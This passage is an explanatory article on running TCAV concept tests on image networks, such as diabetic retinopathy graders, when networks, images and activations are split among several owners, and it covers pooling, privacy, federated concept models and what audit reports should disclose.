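| Record activations | Concept and comparison examples, and the network up to the chosen layer | One list of numbers per image |
| Fit the CAV | Those lists | One direction |
| Compute gradients | Task examples and the whole network | One gradient per task example |
| Calculate the score | The CAV and the gradients | The TCAV score |

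Only the first and third steps require the network or images, and each requires both. For each of these steps, one owner has to send the images or the network to the other.

The owner needs to give a concept supplier only the layers up to the chosen one. The hospital can run its scans through the same early layers and send the activations to the owner, who computes the gradients with the later layers and sends them back. This lets the hospital keep its scans and the owner keep the later layers. The hospital has to trust the gradients it receives, but it can also ask for the logits and check that they match the grades the network gives those scans in normal use.

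### Why outputs alone are not enough

Outside testers can often only submit images and see the network's outputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the class output is a₁ + a₂, and the comparison examples average (1, 1). If the concept examples all have an output of 5, their activations could be (4, 1), which gives the CAV (1, 0), or (1, 4), which gives (0, 1). Both cases produce the same outputs, so the tester can't tell which CAV is right. Training a second network to imitate the first one's outputs doesn't solve this, because the CAV would describe the second network.

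TCAV needs a network's activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to these and the weights "white-box", and access to outputs alone "black-box". White-box access typically excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). TCAV can run without that data, but the analyst then can't check how closely the concept examples resemble it, or retrain the network on data without a suspected correlation.

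Outputs are useful even without activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the results of querying a system reflect how it behaves. Editing the concept out of task examples requires only outputs, so a hospital that can't see activations can remove an aneurysm from a scan and check whether the grade changes. The same edits can also reveal that the owner ran TCAV on a different version of the network from the one in use.

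### Sending images, activations or a finished CAV

A concept supplier who can't share images can run them through the network and send only the results:

| What the supplier sends | What it reveals | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Everything visible, including details that may identify a patient | The labels, unwanted shared features, any fitting method and any later network |
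| Activations for each image | Detailed information about each image, but no picture | Accuracy, outliers, other fitting methods and other comparison sets, in this layer only |
| The number of images and their average activations | A summary of the set | Other comparison sets, using a difference of means |
| The finished CAV | One direction | How it ranks the recipient's own labelled images, and its similarity to other CAVs |

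Activations can reveal information about the images they come from. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, each image produces 100,352 activations, compared with 150,528 numbers in the standard colour input image. Karamalla (2025), in *FedCAPE*, a master's thesis on finding concepts jointly across several data holders, warns that even condensed image features can carry indirect information about local data.

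If the supplier of the concept examples won't share their individual activations, the average activation is more useful than a finished CAV. The recipient can subtract the average of any comparison set from it, and can check the result against random sets of the same size as the concept set. The recipient can do neither with a finished CAV, because it was computed with one particular comparison set. However, the recipient can't tell from the average whether all the concept photographs came from the same camera.

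Even with only a finished CAV, the recipient can still check it on labelled task images, which requires nothing more from the supplier.

### A grading network and a doctor who disagreed

The diabetic retinopathy test by Kim and colleagues shows how these roles affect what a result means. For the grading task, they cite *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). That team, mainly from Google, trained a network on more than 1.6 million photographs of the retina from 238,610 people. The images came from clinics in the EyePACS screening programme, three eye hospitals in India and a public collection. Ophthalmologists, retina specialists and the programme's own graders supplied the grades.

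Kim and colleagues discussed their results with a doctor, who disagreed with the network about level 1, the mildest form of the disease. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are the typical sign of level 1 and scored high, as expected. A level 2 sign, listed in the paper as "aneurysms (HMA)", also scored fairly high. Because the network often graded level 1 as level 2, the doctor said she would like to tell it to give HMA less weight at level 1.

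It isn't clear that this would help. The TCAV score for level 1 describes only the level 1 logit, but the choice between two levels depends on the difference between their logits. If slightly more HMA raises the level 1 logit by 1 and the level 2 logit by 3, HMA pushes the network towards level 2, and the doctor is right. If the increases are 3 and 1 instead, HMA pushes the network towards level 1, and reducing its influence would cause more of the errors she wanted to prevent. An analyst can find out which case holds by computing the sensitivities of both logits on the same images, but acting on the answer is up to the network owner.

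The labels may also be part of the problem. Krause and colleagues report that specialists often disagreed about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage (a small bleed). When there are no other signs, this distinction decides between level 1 and level 2. They also compared the majority grade from three ophthalmologists with the grade three retina specialists agreed on after discussion. Missed microaneurysms caused 36% of the errors in the majority grades, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages another 16%. Two concept suppliers could therefore provide quite different pictures of the signs that separate these levels.

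Kim and colleagues do not say where their medical concept images came from, how many they used or which layer they tested. A reader can't tell whether the score for HMA came from the network's reasoning, the labels or an overlap between the two CAVs.

In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) ran a similar test using public data. They trained their own network and tested six signs of the disease. Microaneurysms ranked highest at level 1, in line with the diagnostic guidelines. At level 2, the highest-ranked sign was a type of abnormal small blood vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Because they had the images, they could look for the reason, and found that several level 2 images contained these vessels. Their level 1 result doesn't settle the earlier disagreement, since it concerns a different network.

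### Pooling examples without sharing images

One hospital may have too few examples of a rare sign. If several hospitals have the same network, they can combine their examples using only counts and averages. Suppose one hospital has 20 concept examples with average activations of (4, 1), and another has 10 with an average of (1, 4). The pooled average is

[20 × (4, 1) + 10 × (1, 4)] / 30 = (90, 60) / 30 = (3, 2)

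This is exactly the average they would get by putting all 30 images in one place. They can pool the comparison examples in the same way. If those average (1, 1), the difference between the two means is (2, 1), and scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV.

Averaging the two hospitals' finished CAVs gives a different direction. The CAVs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average points along (1, 1) because it ignores how many examples each hospital used. The CAVs are also at right angles, so the hospitals' examples may not show the same concept. The pooled average doesn't show this, so the analyst should compare the CAVs before combining them.

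Pooling can also change the score. Karamalla had three data holders group image segments into shared concepts, then computed TCAV scores for the class "basketball". For one holder, the concept of a distant ball scored 0.69 with the local version and 0.34 with the shared version. The closest match in a centralised version, with all the data in one place, scored 0.72. Other concepts' scores barely changed. For example, a nearby ball scored 0.90 with both the local and shared versions. Karamalla matched the shared and centralised concepts by eye, so that comparison is approximate.

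### Why averages give no formal privacy guarantee

Counts and averages reveal less than images, but they provide no formal privacy guarantee. The average of one image is simply that image's activations. Updates can also reveal individual images. If the first hospital adds a picture and its average changes from (4, 1) to (4, 1.2), anyone who has both averages can calculate the new picture's activations:

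21 × (4, 1.2) − 20 × (4, 1) = (4, 5.2)

*Differential privacy* guarantees that changing one image in the data can raise the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method is to limit how much each image can contribute, then add random noise.

This works badly for a small concept set. If the hospital limits each activation vector to length C, replacing one of 20 images can move the average by up to 2C/20 = C/10. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard Gaussian noise for 100,352 activations would be more than 100 times as long as C and would hide the concept.

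A TCAV score is much easier to protect because it is a single number. For a fixed CAV, replacing one of 50 task examples changes the score by at most 0.02, so noise of about 0.03 would be enough for ε = 1. The holder of the task data can therefore publish a useful score with a formal privacy guarantee, but a supplier with 20 images can't do the same for the average activations.

### Shared concepts in jointly trained models

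In federated learning, several organisations train a model together by exchanging model updates instead of data. *Concept-Guided Interpretable Federated Learning* (2024) applies this to concepts with FedCBM, a method in which the participants jointly train one CAV for each concept in a fixed list. Each participant's model measures how far an image lies along each shared CAV, and a linear classifier makes the prediction from those measurements alone. According to Karamalla, a central server averages the participants' CAVs with equal weight, so a hospital with 10 examples counts as much as one with 20.

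FedCBM is designed for a fixed set of participants and a fixed list of concepts. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) allows both to change. Its model has a separate component for each concept, and each participant trains only the components for which it has labels. The server averages each component over the participants that trained it, giving more weight to those with more data. When a new hospital brings a new concept, the server adds a component and adapts the parts of the model that use it. Hospitals that never labelled a concept can still get predictions for it.

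In their main experiments, Fenoglio and colleagues simulated up to 20 participants, some of whom joined during training and brought new concepts. In one task, detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, FedCBM reached 54.6% accuracy. A concept bottleneck model reached 67.6% when trained with the new method and 73.9% when trained on all the data in one place. The set-up favoured the new method because FedCBM wasn't designed for participants who join late. The concept labels came from another AI model, not from doctors.

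They also measured how much differential privacy reduced accuracy on a simulated lung-disease dataset. As they tightened ε from 10 to 1, one version's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 72.7%, while another's fell only from 80.2% to 78.1%. The noise can do less harm to joint training than to a 20-image average, partly because joint training spreads it over thousands of examples.

Both methods train new models, so a hospital can't use them to find out whether the network it already uses relies on aneurysms. Pooling counts and averages can help, as long as every hospital runs the same network on images prepared in the same way.

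### One word, several meanings

Pooling relies on all the suppliers meaning the same thing by a concept's name. One clinic might label small haemorrhages "microaneurysm" while another does not. The pooled CAV would then reflect a mixture of the two definitions, weighted towards the larger clinic's.

Fenoglio and colleagues simulated disagreements by swapping concept labels at some participants. When they selected 30% of the concepts and 30% of the participants, accuracy hardly changed, even if they swapped all the selected labels. At 60% of each, accuracy fell noticeably, especially on the smaller dataset. These results suggest that occasional disagreements do little harm to accuracy, but we can't tell from steady accuracy which definition the model has learned. Swapped labels also only roughly imitate two clinics that consistently use different cutoffs for the same concept.

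The problem is harder in fairness tests. Kim and colleagues note that curated examples for testing concepts such as gender are readily available, and cite a collection of photographs made for face recognition research. Whoever labels such a collection decides whether "female" refers to a person's appearance, an official record or the person's own description. The score also depends on who is in the photographs. If most of the women have long hair and most of the men have short hair, a network that responds to hair length could get a high score for "female" even if it ignores every other difference between the women and the men.

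A company that tests its own network could try several reasonable definitions of a concept and report the most reassuring result. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the definition before anyone sees a score and by getting the concept examples from a supplier with no stake in the outcome.

### When the network changes

A CAV belongs to one layer of one network. Retraining might move the activity that represents stripes from the first neuron to the second, and the old CAV (1, 0) would then measure something else. The software would still produce a score, so the analyst needs to confirm that the CAV was made from the version of the network being tested. Each update to the network requires a new CAV, and a recipient who has only the old CAV or the old averages needs the supplier's help to get one.

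Changes in image preparation also matter. Krause and colleagues increased their network's input from 299 × 299 to 779 × 779 pixels. They estimate that a microaneurysm might cover one pixel or less at the lower resolution and about 6.8 pixels at the higher one. A supplier who shrinks the photographs to save space could therefore erase the microaneurysms its examples are meant to show. Their final system also combined ten separately trained networks, each of which would need its own CAV.

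### Trusting the supplier

A recipient who can't see the concept examples relies on the supplier's labels, selection and honesty. The examples also need protection, because altering them can change a test's result, as Brown and Kvinge showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

Karamalla discusses what a group of organisations should do with a CAV that comes from only one member. Accepting it unchecked could exaggerate the concept's importance for everyone else or reveal something distinctive about that member's data. Rejecting it could lose a rare but important concept. Karamalla suggests testing whether the CAV behaves consistently on the other members' data, and giving it less weight until another member confirms it. Both are untested proposals for future work, but each hospital could easily try the first on its own labelled scans. If the CAV works at only one hospital,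 the group should compare definitions and cameras before using it.

### What a report should disclose

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* concludes that people can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used. For a concept test, another party needs the following information to repeat the work:

- **Roles:** who owned the network, supplied each set of images and ran each step, and whether any of them had a stake in the result.
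- **Access:** whether the analyst had the images, the activations, the averages or only a finished CAV, and who computed the gradients.
- **Network:** the exact version, the layer, and how the images were resized or otherwise prepared.
- **Concept and comparison examples:** the written definition, who applied it, the number of images from each supplier, and the files or a way to request them. For private images, the supplier can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that an authorised checker can later confirm that nothing has changed.
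- **Task examples:** how many there were, how the analyst selected them, and whether their class came from human labels or the network's predictions.
- **Calculation:** the code, fitting method and settings, random seeds, number of runs, and every combination of concept, class and layer that the analyst tried.
- **Results:** the CAVs, the score from each run, the baseline scores and the average sensitivities.

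Storås and Sundgaard provide much of this information. They used 45 concept examples for each sign and 20 sets of 45 comparison examples, and balanced the other signs of disease between the two groups. They identify the layer as the last block before the network's prediction layer and say they computed the scores on 50 randomly chosen images per grade. The code and datasets are public.

This openness also lets readers see the weak points. Only one of their collections had labels for new, fragile blood vessels, and only 49 of its images showed them. Using 45 as concept examples leaves four for checking the CAV. The same collection was also part of the network's training data, so these examples were not fully independent of the network. Testing six signs at four grades takes 24 tests. At their threshold of 0.05, 24 tests of meaningless concepts would produce about one false positive on average.
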